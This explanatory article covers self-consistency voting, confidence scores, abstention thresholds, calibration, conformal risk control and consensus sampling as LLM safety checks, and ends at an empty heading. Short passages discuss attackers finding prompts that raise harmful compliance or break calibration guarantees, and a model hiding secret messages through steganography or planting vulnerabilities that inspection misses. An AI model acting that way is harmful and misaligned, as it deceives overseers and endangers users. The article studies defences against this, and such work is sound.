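# Self-consistency and low-confidence abstention as safety measures for large language models

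## What the two checks are and how they are computed

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of this text is false or harmful, and the wording seldom shows it. Self-consistency and low-confidence abstention are two checks that developers can put between the model and the user to catch such outputs. For self-consistency, a system sends the same prompt to the model several times and returns the most common answer. For low-confidence abstention, it computes a score meant to track how likely an answer is to be right, and withholds the answer when the score is low. A system can easily combine the two by using the share of sampled answers that agree as the score.

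Both checks measure how strongly the model favors an output, either by whether it gives the same answer on another run or by how much probability it assigned to the answer. Neither compares the output with the facts or with any standard of harm. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "consistency hypothesis" for the assumption that consistent answers tend to be correct. This assumption is reasonable for many questions but clearly false for some.

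### From a prompt to a decision

Before each token, the model computes a number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random in proportion to them, which is why one prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. With logits $z$ and temperature $T$, token $k$ has probability

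$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the same formula to correct the confidence scores of image and document classifiers, and describes its extremes. As $T$ grows, all options approach equal probability, and as $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of the top option approaches 1. Always taking the top token is called greedy decoding. Ten greedy runs should give the same answer ten times, so their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right.

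Suppose a user asks for the year of an event, and ten samples give 1912 six times, 1921 three times and 1902 once. The majority answer is 1912 and the agreement rate is 0.6. Suppose also that these shares match the model's probabilities at temperature 1 and that each year is a single token. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the same model would give 1912 in about 78% of samples. Agreement rates are thus comparable only when the samples come from the same temperature. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty and drew one further answer at 0.1 as the model's best attempt.

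Whatever the score, the rest of the procedure is the same. The system computes the score, compares it with a threshold, and answers or withholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write this for image classifiers as a pair of functions: $f$ produces the answer and $g$ determines whether the system releases it,

$$g_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

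where $\kappa$ is the confidence score and $\theta$ the threshold. The idea was already about sixty years old when they applied it to deep networks. Withholding can mean an "I don't know", a question back to the user, a halt in a longer task or a handover to a person. Choosing $\theta$ so that the error rate stays under a target is a statistical problem of its own. Some scores depend on the prompt alone and flag inputs unlike the training data, and the comparison with a threshold works in the same way for those.

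### Three failures, and the difference between abstaining and refusing

*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three situations in which a model should abstain.

A model can give a wrong answer to an answerable question. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the drug sotorasib. Asked about the drug's target, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, even when the instructions are identical. They call this kind of arbitrary error a confabulation. Their method addresses only confabulations, not errors that a model repeats every time, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

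Another error is an invented answer to an unanswerable question, such as what a medieval king dreamt on a particular night. A majority vote can only pick the most common invention, so the system has to withhold its answer.

Harmfulness is a separate problem from inaccuracy. For example, correct instructions for making a poison are more dangerous than incorrect ones.

Abstention is withholding an answer because of uncertainty or missing information, as when a system is unsure of a birth date. Refusal is declining a request because fulfilling it would be harmful. A system should refuse to explain nerve agent synthesis even if every sample contains the same flawless recipe.

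Much of the literature uses "abstention" for both. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, define it as the refusal to answer a query, and count a refusal on grounds of harm as one form of it. Their scheme is useful all the same, because it keeps the grounds for withholding separate. It has three parts: the query, the model and human values. For a prompt $x$ and a candidate response $y$, a system designer supplies

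- $a(x)$, the degree to which the query is answerable;
- $c(x,y)$, the model's confidence in the response;
- $h(x)$ and $h(x,y)$, how far the query, and the query together with the response, accord with human values.

Each value runs from 0 to 1. The system withholds its answer completely if any value is 0, and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, a function $M$ chosen by the designer, such as a weighted average or a set of cut-offs, combines the values into a degree of partial abstention, for example an answer with a caveat.

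Of the three failures, unanswerable questions correspond to $a$, wrong answers to $c$, and harmful outputs to $h$. A confidence threshold provides only $c$. Wen and colleagues note that answerability and human values are hard to express in terms of model confidence. The threshold can still stop a harmful output if its confidence score is low, which is possible when safety training has made the model likely to decline such requests. Whether this happens needs to be measured for each model and each kind of attack.

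### Self-consistency began as a way to get sums right

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method at Google Research, and their purpose was accuracy in reasoning. They started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples so that the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. The usual practice was to decode greedily and accept the one chain that resulted. Wang and colleagues instead sampled many chains at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, extracted the final answer from each, threw the reasoning away and took the majority vote:

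$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the $i$-th answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts votes. In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The greedy chain subtracts only the first 20 miles and gives 40 as the distance between the stops. The sampled chains shown reach the correct answer, 25, in different ways. The paper's hypothesis was that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones reach a range of answers.

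With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. This requires 40 generations per question instead of one, although Wang and colleagues report that 5 or 10 samples bring most of the gain.

Wang and colleagues mention safety only in their paper's ethics statement, as future work. The link to abstention comes from a short passage in the additional studies, where they observe that the share of samples agreeing with the majority correlates strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggest treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. The use of self-consistency as a warning signal depends more on this observation than on the vote itself. The vote also doesn't check the reasoning that precedes each final answer. In one of the paper's examples, two sampled chains correctly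 deny that Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, but one of them relies on two population figures that Wang and colleagues concede are not exactly right.

The original method needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) extends it to free-form text. The system samples eight responses, puts them into one prompt and instructs the model to select the most consistent. With the model PaLM 2-L, this scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for ordinary voting. On TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions where exact matching is impossible, the truthfulness score rose from 62.1 under greedy decoding to 67.7. GSM8K accuracy fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16, and Chen and colleagues suspect that long prompts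 and the model's imperfect counting were the cause. A further drawback for abstention is that the method returns only a choice, with no number to compare against a threshold.

### Agreement rate and likelihood

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines the agreement rate as $f^*/n$, where $f^*$ is the number of times the most common answer occurs in $n$ samples. Computing it takes $n$ generations and requires only the text of the answers, so it works on a model behind a commercial interface. It is also a noisy estimate. If a model has a 0.6 probability of answering 1912, the share of 1912 among ten samples has a standard error of about 0.15, and quadrupling the number of samples only halves that error.

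Definitions of self-consistency vary. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term for a method that takes 4 samples per question by default and 32 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and chooses the majority answer. The method's confidence is the average of the scores that the model stated in the majority's responses, so it can be low even when every sample agrees.

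Sequence log-likelihood needs only one generation. The model has already computed a probability for each token of the answer, and the log-probability of the whole answer $s$ is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. The sum penalises longer answers. If every token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer has probability 0.59 and a twenty-token answer has probability 0.12. The common remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens $m$. The exponential of the result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. Farquhar and colleagues note that this normalisation has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

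Likelihood takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to token probabilities. A more serious problem is that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability of one answer between them. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also objects that token-level probabilities mix variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning. Wang and colleagues found another weakness when they weighted each vote by the probability of its chain. With length-normalised probabilities, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, practically the same as the 74.4% of the plain vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all its chains. They took this to mean that the model could not distinguish well between its correct and incorrect solutions.

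### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), proposed measuring the spread of meanings rather than of word strings. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. Two answers go into one group if each entails the other, given the question. A second language model, or a smaller one trained for the task, checks the entailment. The probability of a group $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of its members, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1, and the semantic entropy is

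$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, \log P(c \mid x)$$

Farquhar and colleagues add a discrete form for models that do not expose token probabilities. It replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples that fall into the group, and they report that it performs about as well. For the ten samples above this gives

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give $\ln 10$, about 2.30. Ten identical answers give exactly 0, and they give 0 whether the year they name is right or wrong.

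Unlike the agreement rate, entropy depends on how the answers outside the largest group are divided. A split of six to four and a split of six to one, one, one and one both have an agreement rate of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. Papers also use different formulas for entropy. Tomani and colleagues take the unweighted average of $-\log p$ over the groups, while Farquhar's form weights each group by its probability. Using sample shares as the probabilities, a split of six, three and one gives 1.34 with the first formula and 0.90 with the second, so a threshold set for one would be meaningless for the other.

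Computing the score requires sampling several answers (Farquhar and colleagues used ten) and running entailment checks on them. Their procedure compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, in both directions, so it takes 18 checks when ten answers all agree and up to 90 when they all differ. The grouping can also be wrong. In one of their examples, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The procedure counted these as different meanings, so the score wrongly indicated a confabulation.

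### Confidence in words and numbers

A system can also ask the model for its confidence, usually by showing it the question and its answer and requesting a probability that the answer is correct. This takes one short extra reply and requires no access to the model's internals. A variant in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* does require token probabilities. When the model is about to write the first decimal of its score, the software averages the digits 0 to 9, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using whichever digit the model writes. Tomani and colleagues count hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in the ordinary answer, so they don't need to ask for a score.

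According to *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, earlier work found that a model's stated confidence tends to be too high and is less reliable than quantities taken from token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's preferences that most chat models undergo, can worsen the calibration of token probabilities, and that stated confidence can then be the better calibrated of the two. Both findings can hold if which measure is more reliable depends on how developers trained the model. Rewording the prompt does not reliably fix the overconfidence, though combining stated confidence with sampling can help.

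In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic developed a signal that falls between stated confidence and likelihood. The model first proposes an answer. A second prompt asks whether this answer is true or false, and the score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to "True". Computing it takes one more short call to the model and access to token probabilities. Showing the model several of its other samples alongside the candidate improves the result but requires generating them. The task is made harder because models tend to rate their own samples as plausible, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that in their set-up a model cannot distinguish text it wrote from text that somebody else supplied. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer ("I know"), from the question alone.

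| Signal | Cost per question | Token probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Several generations, often 4 to 40 | No |
| Sequence log-likelihood | One generation | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | About ten generations plus entailment checks | Yes; not in the discrete form |
| Stated confidence | One generation and a short reply | No, unless read from digit probabilities |
| Hedge-word count | One generation | No |
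| P(True) | One generation and a short call, more with extra samples | Yes |

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts several dozen methods by the access to the model they require. It lists semantic entropy among those that need the model's internals, but only the original form of semantic entropy does.

### Agreement with what?

Ten samples from one prompt differ only in the random draw. If they agree, the answer does not depend on chance, but it may still depend on how the question is phrased. A model may answer 1912 ten times out of ten to one wording and 1921 to another, which sampling from a single prompt would never reveal. To test for this, a system can paraphrase the question and compare the answers across versions. Ou and colleagues therefore treat the input and the decoding process as separate sources of uncertainty.

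Comparing answers from different models varies the training as well. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes this as a separate line of work, with methods such as MUSE and Cross-CheckGPT that compute a confidence score from the consensus of several systems. An error peculiar to one model should show up as disagreement, but an error that all the models learned from similar web text will not. Wang and colleagues call their method a "self-ensemble" to distinguish it from a vote between models, which did much worse in their tests than sampling from a single model. Those tests compared accuracy, however, so a vote between models could still be a good way to identify doubtful answers.

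P(True) compares a model's answer with the same model's later judgment of it, which can be too favorable or too harsh. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) use "self-consistency" in a wider sense, for giving the same answer across contexts. They tested OpenAI models on integer sequences with more than one valid continuation. Average consistency ranged from 67% to 82%, and even highly consistent models usually assigned substantial probability to the alternatives. The models also judged their own consistency poorly, sometimes overrating it and sometimes underrating it, so asking a model how consistent it is cannot replace sampling its answers.

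### Measuring whether a score is any good

In a hypothetical set of ten questions that includes the 1912 question, the model answers each question ten times, and the agreement rate is the confidence score. Six of the ten majority answers are correct, with agreement rates of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The 0.6 is for the 1912 question, assuming 1912 is right. The other four are wrong, with rates of 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The wrong answer at 1.0 is a consistent error, because the model gave the same false year all ten times.

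Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's notation, $g(x)$ is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the expected value of $g(x)$, and selective risk is the expected value of the loss times $g(x)$, divided by coverage. The following are coverage and selective risk at a few thresholds.

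| Threshold | Answered | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.55 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 33% |

A modest threshold removes three of the four errors without withholding any correct answers. Raising it to 0.70 withholds the answer 1912, which was correct. Raising it further increases the error rate among the answers the system gives, because it keeps discarding correct answers but still gives the consistent error.

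AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The three wrong answers with low agreement score below all six correct answers, which contributes 18 to the total. The consistent error ties with two correct answers, which adds 1, and scores above the other four, which adds nothing. The AUROC is therefore 19/24, or about 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

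Calibration is a different property. Guo and colleagues define it through frequencies: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure the shortfall they sort predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

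This is the expected calibration error. With two bins divided at 0.5, the seven answers in the upper bin have a mean confidence of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.86, while the three in the lower bin have a mean confidence of 0.40 and an accuracy of zero. The error comes to 0.14. (Real evaluations use more bins and far more questions.)

If every score $s$ is replaced with $0.9 + s/10$, the scores run from 0.93 to 1.00, although only 60% of the answers are correct, and the calibration error rises to 0.37. The order of the answers does not change, so AUROC is still 0.79. A threshold of 0.97 releases the same six answers that 0.70 released before, so coverage and selective risk are also unchanged. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the general point that a score used to decide what to withhold has to rank answers coherently but need not be a true probability. Conversely, a score of 0.6 for every question would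 be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. Guo and colleagues fit a single temperature on held-out data and divide the logits by it, which changes the confidence in the top answer but not which answer is on top. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked miscalibrated at first, but a similar adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't fix poor ranking. The consistent error still ties with the best correct answers, so any threshold high enough to withhold it withholds all ten.

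## What can be proved about voting and withholding answers

### Where to put the threshold

The right threshold depends on how costly an error is compared with giving no answer. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, for some number $t$ between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

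$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)\,t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The denominator is positive, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when $p > t$. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 to 3 points and 0.9 to 9 points. Conversely, if the penalty for an error is $c$ points, the system should answer only when $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions of test questions. (Their text gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Most benchmarks grade without a penalty, which corresponds to $t = 0$, where a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. The threshold rule is much older than language models. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*,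 Kotte (2026) credits Chow (1970) and two later papers with the general result that the best selective system puts a threshold on the calibrated risk of error.

Calibration matters because $p$ is the actual probability of being right, not the number the model reports. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a model reports 0.9 on a group of questions where it is right 60% of the time. It answers them all and scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points per question, when abstaining would have scored zero. A model that reports 0.6 on questions it would get right 90% of the time abstains and forgoes 0.6 points per question. Kalai and colleagues note that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are often calibrated.

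Poor ranking also loses points, even when the confidence score is calibrated. Suppose a model's confidence score is 0.8 on every question in a group, but it is right 100% of the time on half of them and 60% of the time on the other half. It answers everything and averages 0.2 points per question. If the score separated the two halves, the model could abstain on the harder half and average 0.5.

The same derivation applies to harm if $p$ is the probability that an output is harmless. If releasing a dangerous recipe is 999 times as bad as a useful answer is good, the threshold is 0.999. Confidence that an answer is correct does not measure this $p$. Such a high threshold would also be hard to check by sampling. A model that responds harmlessly with probability 0.9 has about a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row, so ten harmless samples cannot reliably distinguish 0.9 from 0.999.

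### What a majority vote does to accuracy

Consider a question with two possible answers and a model whose samples are each right with probability $p$. The majority of three independent samples is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.6$, a majority of three votes is correct with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. For $p = 0.4$, the probability is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. Voting raises accuracy when $p$ is above one half and lowers it when $p$ is below, and more votes make the change larger. With 11 votes the probabilities are 0.753 and 0.247, and with 101 votes they are about 0.98 and 0.02. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result for juries in 1785.

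A set of questions usually contains both kinds. If a model is right with probability 0.6 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, its average accuracy is 0.5 before the vote and 0.5 after it, but half the questions have got worse. Other mixtures give other averages:

| Mixture of questions | One sample | Three votes | Limit of many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.6, half at 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
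| 70% at 0.6, 30% at 0.4 | 54% | 55.9% | 70% |
| 40% at 1.0, 60% at 0.4 | 64% | 61.1% | 40% |

In the second row, voting raises average accuracy but makes errors almost certain on nearly a third of the questions. In the third row, voting lowers accuracy even though the model is right more often than not on average, because voting can't improve results on the questions it always gets right and worsens them on the rest. Experiments have also found losses from voting on real questions. An average accuracy above one half is therefore no reason to expect voting to help. The effect depends on the share of questions on which the correct answer is the model's most likely answer.

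With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a large vote without a majority, provided it is more probable than any single wrong answer. If it has probability 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each, a large vote will almost always choose it, but if one wrong answer has 0.45, the vote will almost always choose that instead. Voting therefore suits problems where mistakes scatter across many answers, as Wang and colleagues supposed they do in arithmetic. Voting adds little when the whole answer is a single token, because greedy decoding already returns the most probable answer and a large vote at temperature 1 converges to the same one. It can do better than greedy decoding when the model reasons first, because it adds up the probability of many different chains that reach the same answer.

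Samples from one prompt are independent draws, unlike the opinions of jurors who have heard the same lawyers. But they all come from the same distribution, so taking more of them only gives a better estimate of which answer the model is most likely to give.

The same arithmetic applies to a choice between complying with a harmful request and declining it. If a model complies in 40% of samples, a majority vote over three samples lowers the rate to 35.2%. If an attacker finds a wording that raises the model's rate to 60%, the vote raises it further, to 64.8%.

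### Withholding the answer when the votes disagree

A system might instead answer only when all three samples agree. At $p = 0.6$, the samples are unanimously right with probability 0.216 and unanimously wrong with probability 0.064, so the system answers 28% of the time and is right in 77% of those cases. At $p = 0.4$, it also answers 28% of the time but is right in only 23% of those cases. On the set split evenly between the two kinds of question, the check withholds 72% of answers, and the answers it lets through are still exactly 50% accurate. Agreement is equally common on both halves, so it doesn't indicate which half a question belongs to.

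The check works much better when the model has no clear favorite on the questions it gets wrong. Suppose that half the questions have $p = 0.95$ and the other half have $p = 0.5$. One sample is right 72.5% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right 74.6% of the time. If the model answers only when all three samples agree, it answers 55% of the questions and gets 89% of those right.

Kalai and colleagues give examples that resemble each situation. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. No vote could have produced the right date, but the disagreement would have been a good reason to abstain. They also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, so a vote would have returned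 a wrong number.

They also prove that a calibrated base model must make some errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern it could learn. Its error rate on these facts is at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result doesn't apply to every system. One that consists of a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never make such errors, because it would abstain on nearly everything.

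### Conformal abstention

None of this determines what threshold a developer should choose for a real model, whose values of $p$ nobody knows. Conformal methods choose it from data. The developer collects a calibration set of $n$ questions with known answers, runs the model on them, and records for each question a confidence score and whether the answer was correct. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, assign a loss of 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. If $L_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the calibration set at threshold $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ is the error rate that the developer will tolerate, the method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

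$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The lowest such threshold makes the system abstain least. With 99 calibration questions and a tolerance of 5%, the condition requires the number of wrong answers plus one to be at most 5, so the system may answer up to four of the 99 wrongly. At the same tolerance, with fewer than 19 questions, no threshold can satisfy the condition, even one at which the system never answers.

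The guarantee is that the expected loss on a new question is at most $\alpha$. It requires no assumption about how the model works or whether its scores are calibrated, and the proof is short:

1. Add the new question to the calibration set, and let $\lambda^*$ be the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ questions is at most $\alpha$.
2. The new question contributes a loss of at most 1, which the formula already allows for. The chosen threshold is therefore at least as high as $\lambda^*$.
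3. Raising the threshold can turn an answer into an abstention but never the reverse, so the loss on the new question is no greater at the chosen threshold than at $\lambda^*$.
4. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. Its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is then the average over all of them, which is at most $\alpha$.

The fourth step is where the bound depends on future inputs resembling the calibration set. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the $n+1$ questions is equally probable. If the developer calibrates on trivia and users ask about drug doses, the new question is not equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, and the proof fails at that step. Someone who is trying to extract harmful content breaks the condition deliberately, by searching for prompts on which the system behaves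 differently than it did in testing. (Other proofs deal with unfamiliar inputs by letting the system ask for help.)

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro. The system generated one answer greedily and ten more at temperature 0.9. Its confidence score was the number of the ten that matched the first, as judged by the model itself. On two public question sets, the calibrated thresholds kept the error rate within the chosen bound. On Temporal Sequences, which contains long answers, the system abstained considerably less with the match count than with a score based on log-probability. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, it abstained about equally often with either score.

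The guarantee holds even when the model makes consistent errors, but the system answers fewer questions as a result. Suppose the tolerance is 5%, and on 8% of questions the model gives a wrong answer that all ten samples match. Any threshold that accepts answers with ten matches also accepts these errors, so the system can stay within the bound only by abstaining on every question.

### Which errors the bound counts

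The loss in this method counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A system that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong has a loss of 5% and meets a 5% bound, though its selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, is 50%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that ordinary acceptance thresholds do not in general guarantee selective risk. Selective risk is harder to bound because it can rise when the threshold rises, as it did in the earlier ten-question example, and the third step of the proof then fails. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that, for this reason, the binary search Geifman and El-Yaniv used can miss a suitable threshold.

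Kotte uses a procedure that does bound selective risk. It starts at the highest threshold and works down. At each threshold $\lambda$ it takes the observed error rate among the $n_\lambda$ calibration answers that the system would release, adds a safety margin, and checks whether

$$\hat{R}(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n_\lambda}} \le \alpha$$

The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate among released answers is then at most $\alpha$. Because of the margin, a threshold can pass at a 10% error target and $\delta = 0.1$ only if the system releases at least 150 calibration answers with no errors, or at least 600 if 5% are wrong. Kotte also tests tighter margins that need less data under some conditions.

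No margin helps if the model is simply wrong too often. Let $\mu$ be its error rate when it answers everything, and imagine a perfect score, so that every answer the system withholds is a wrong one. If it withholds a share $a$ of the answers, errors make up $(\mu - a)/(1-a)$ of the rest. Keeping this at or below $\alpha$ requires

$$a \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

A system with an imperfect confidence score must withhold more answers than one with a perfect score, which ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. In Kotte's experiments with open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, the average error rate on NQ Open, a set of factual questions, was 80%. Reducing the error rate among the answers given to 10% would mean withholding 78% of answers even with a perfect score. On a task of finding names in text, the largest model had an error rate of 24%, so it would have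 to withhold at least 15.6% of answers to meet the same target. Average reported confidence in these experiments was between 74% and 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, so reported confidence would have given little warning of high error rates.

Kotte, an independent researcher, also measured in a preprint what happens when inputs change. Thresholds calibrated on one dataset missed the error target on 14 of 16 transfers to another. A method that continually adjusts the threshold in response to feedback also missed it on 14, at every step size tested, though it helped when inputs changed gradually. All these transfers were hard cases, because the model's error rate was above the target before any abstention.

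Both kinds of guarantee are averages over questions. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out that conformal methods do not directly provide assurance about any one prediction. For example, an average error of 5% could be 1% on the 90% of questions that are routine and 41% on the other 10%. The bound in Abbasi-Yadkori's method is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. Another result in the same paper implies that a developer with 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% tolerance can be 90% sure that the true loss is at most about 8.3%.

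The labels that mark answers as correct or incorrect can also be wrong. On Temporal Sequences, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the model to judge whether each answer matched the reference answer. They checked 100 of these judgments themselves and found four mistakes. They conclude that the measured error rate could be up to 5 percentage points below the true one, so a measured 5% could be 10%.

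### Consensus sampling

A developer could apply conformal abstention to harm by counting harmful outputs instead of wrong ones, provided that somebody can label them. But a model could hide a secret message in an ordinary image or text (steganography), or plant a vulnerability in a long program, in ways that nobody can reliably detect by inspecting the output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a procedure for such cases that compares how probable the output is under several different models, without judging the output itself. It works on the principle that an output is more likely to be safe if several models could have produced it.

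The procedure takes $k$ models, a number $s$ of them that the developer is willing to assume are safe, and a number of rounds $R$. It does not need to know which models are the safe ones. For a given prompt, let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives to output $y$, and let $p_{(1)}(y) \le p_{(2)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(k)}(y)$ be the same $k$ probabilities in increasing order. Each round has three steps:

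1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and sample an output $y$ from it.
2. Compute the probability of $y$ under every model.
3. Release $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)}$$

This is the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the mean of all $k$, so it is never above 1. If the procedure has released nothing after $R$ rounds, it abstains.

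The procedure rarely releases an output to which only one model assigns a high probability, because the ratio then has a large denominator and a small numerator. When all the models assign an output similar probabilities, the procedure nearly always releases it. If the $k$ models are copies of one model, the ratio is exactly 1 and the procedure releases the first sample it draws. The method therefore provides no protection when all the samples come from a single model, as in self-consistency.

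### Why the risk is bounded

Let $U$ be any set of unsafe outputs, and let $p_i(U)$ be the probability that model $i$ produces one of them. By the theorem, the probability of releasing an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the mean of $p_i(U)$ over the $s$ safest models.

In step 1, the procedure draws $y$ with probability equal to the mean of all $k$ probabilities, because it picks the model at random. This is also the denominator of the ratio in step 3. Multiplying the two, the denominator cancels, and the probability that a given round draws and releases $y$ is

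$$g(y) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)$$

There are at most $R$ rounds, so the probability of releasing something in $U$ is at most $R\sum_{y \in U} g(y)$. Now let $S$ be the $s$ models with the lowest risk $p_i(U)$. For each output, the sum of the $s$ smallest probabilities cannot exceed the sum over any other $s$ models, including those in $S$. Hence

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe}] \;\le\; R\sum_{y\in U}\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y) \;\le\; R\sum_{y\in U}\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in S}p_i(y) \;=\; R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U)$$

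which proves the theorem. The proof uses no property of $U$, so the bound holds for every definition of "unsafe" at once, including ones that nobody has thought of. It also puts no restriction on the other $k - s$ models, which an attacker may control completely.

### How often it abstains

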